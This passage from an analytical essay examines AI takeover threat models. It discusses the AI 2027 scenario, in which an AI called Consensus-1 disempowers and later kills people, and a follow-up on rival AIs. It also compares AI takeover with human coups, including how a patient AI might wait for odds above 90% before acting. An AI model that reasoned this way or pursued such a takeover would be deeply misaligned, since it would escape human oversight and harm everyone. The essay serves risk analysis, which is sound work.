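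Loss of control, disarmament and extinction come at different times. People lose their last plausible chance of staying in control at the end of 2027. By 2029, everyone knows that the AIs could easily overpower them. Consensus-1 starts killing people only in 2030, when the robot economy has filled the space available to it and people are in the way of further growth. It doesn't kill them in self-defence, so these deaths fit step 6 poorly and are closer to Soares's argument that an indifferent AI would have other uses for the Earth.

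The scenario requires robot production to expand extraordinarily fast. By the end of 2028, its factories are making a million robots a month, or 12 million a year. That is more than Denain and Rivière thought plausible even for the end of 2030, although their estimate covered only humanoids and didn't assume that superintelligent AIs would run the factories.

The scenario shows how the steps could fit together, but it isn't evidence that they will. When it came out, its authors' median forecasts ranged from 2028 to 2035, and they also wrote an ending in which people stay in control. A detailed story can seem more likely than it is. If a story depends on six developments, each with an 80% chance of following from the ones before, it has about a 26% chance of coming true.

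The AI Futures Project's follow-up, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors only a month behind. This is closer to the world Barnett expects, in which several AIs could check one another. But rivalry gives each company a reason not to stop, and the AIs could still make a deal that excludes people.

### Would it be like a coup?

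People often seize power with little bloodshed. Just under half of all coup attempts involve any deaths, according to *Will there be blood?* (De Bruin, 2019). Plotters have good reasons to avoid a fight, because they usually need the rest of the army to accept the result, and soldiers who would tolerate a new president may refuse to shoot their comrades.

An AI might be even more careful than human coup plotters. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts, a success rate of about 54%. A patient AI that faced little risk of shutdown might want odds above 90%, as in the earlier calculation based on Saklakov's model, so it would pass up many opportunities that human plotters would take. By the time it acted, people might be so unable to resist that few would die in the takeover itself.

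A bungled attempt could be much bloodier. De Bruin's *How Coups Escalate to Civil War* (2016) notes that about a quarter of civil wars begin when a country's security forces split after a failed coup. An AI that controlled all the drones and communications wouldn't face a split among human soldiers. But if different AIs controlled different parts of the army, one of them could resist, and people might die in the fighting.

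The aftermath of coups is less encouraging than the coups themselves. Aaskoven and Bjørnskov report in *Repression after Coups* that coups tend to lead to more repression and economic decline. In Latin America and the Caribbean since 1920, repression has increased most after the overthrow of left-wing leaders, who often had the support of organisations that could mobilise large numbers of people. So new rulers seem to have been harshest where they faced the greatest threat of resistance, which fits the reasoning behind step 5.

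Even a brutal junta needs farmers, engineers, taxpayers and soldiers, so it can't kill most of the population without ruining the country it wants to rule. An AI would face the same constraint only until machines had taken over the work. Coups are therefore a better guide to how an AI might take power than to how it would treat people afterwards. In *AI 2027*, the killing comes only two and a half years after the last chance to keep control, and people spend much of that time growing more confident that the AIs are safe.
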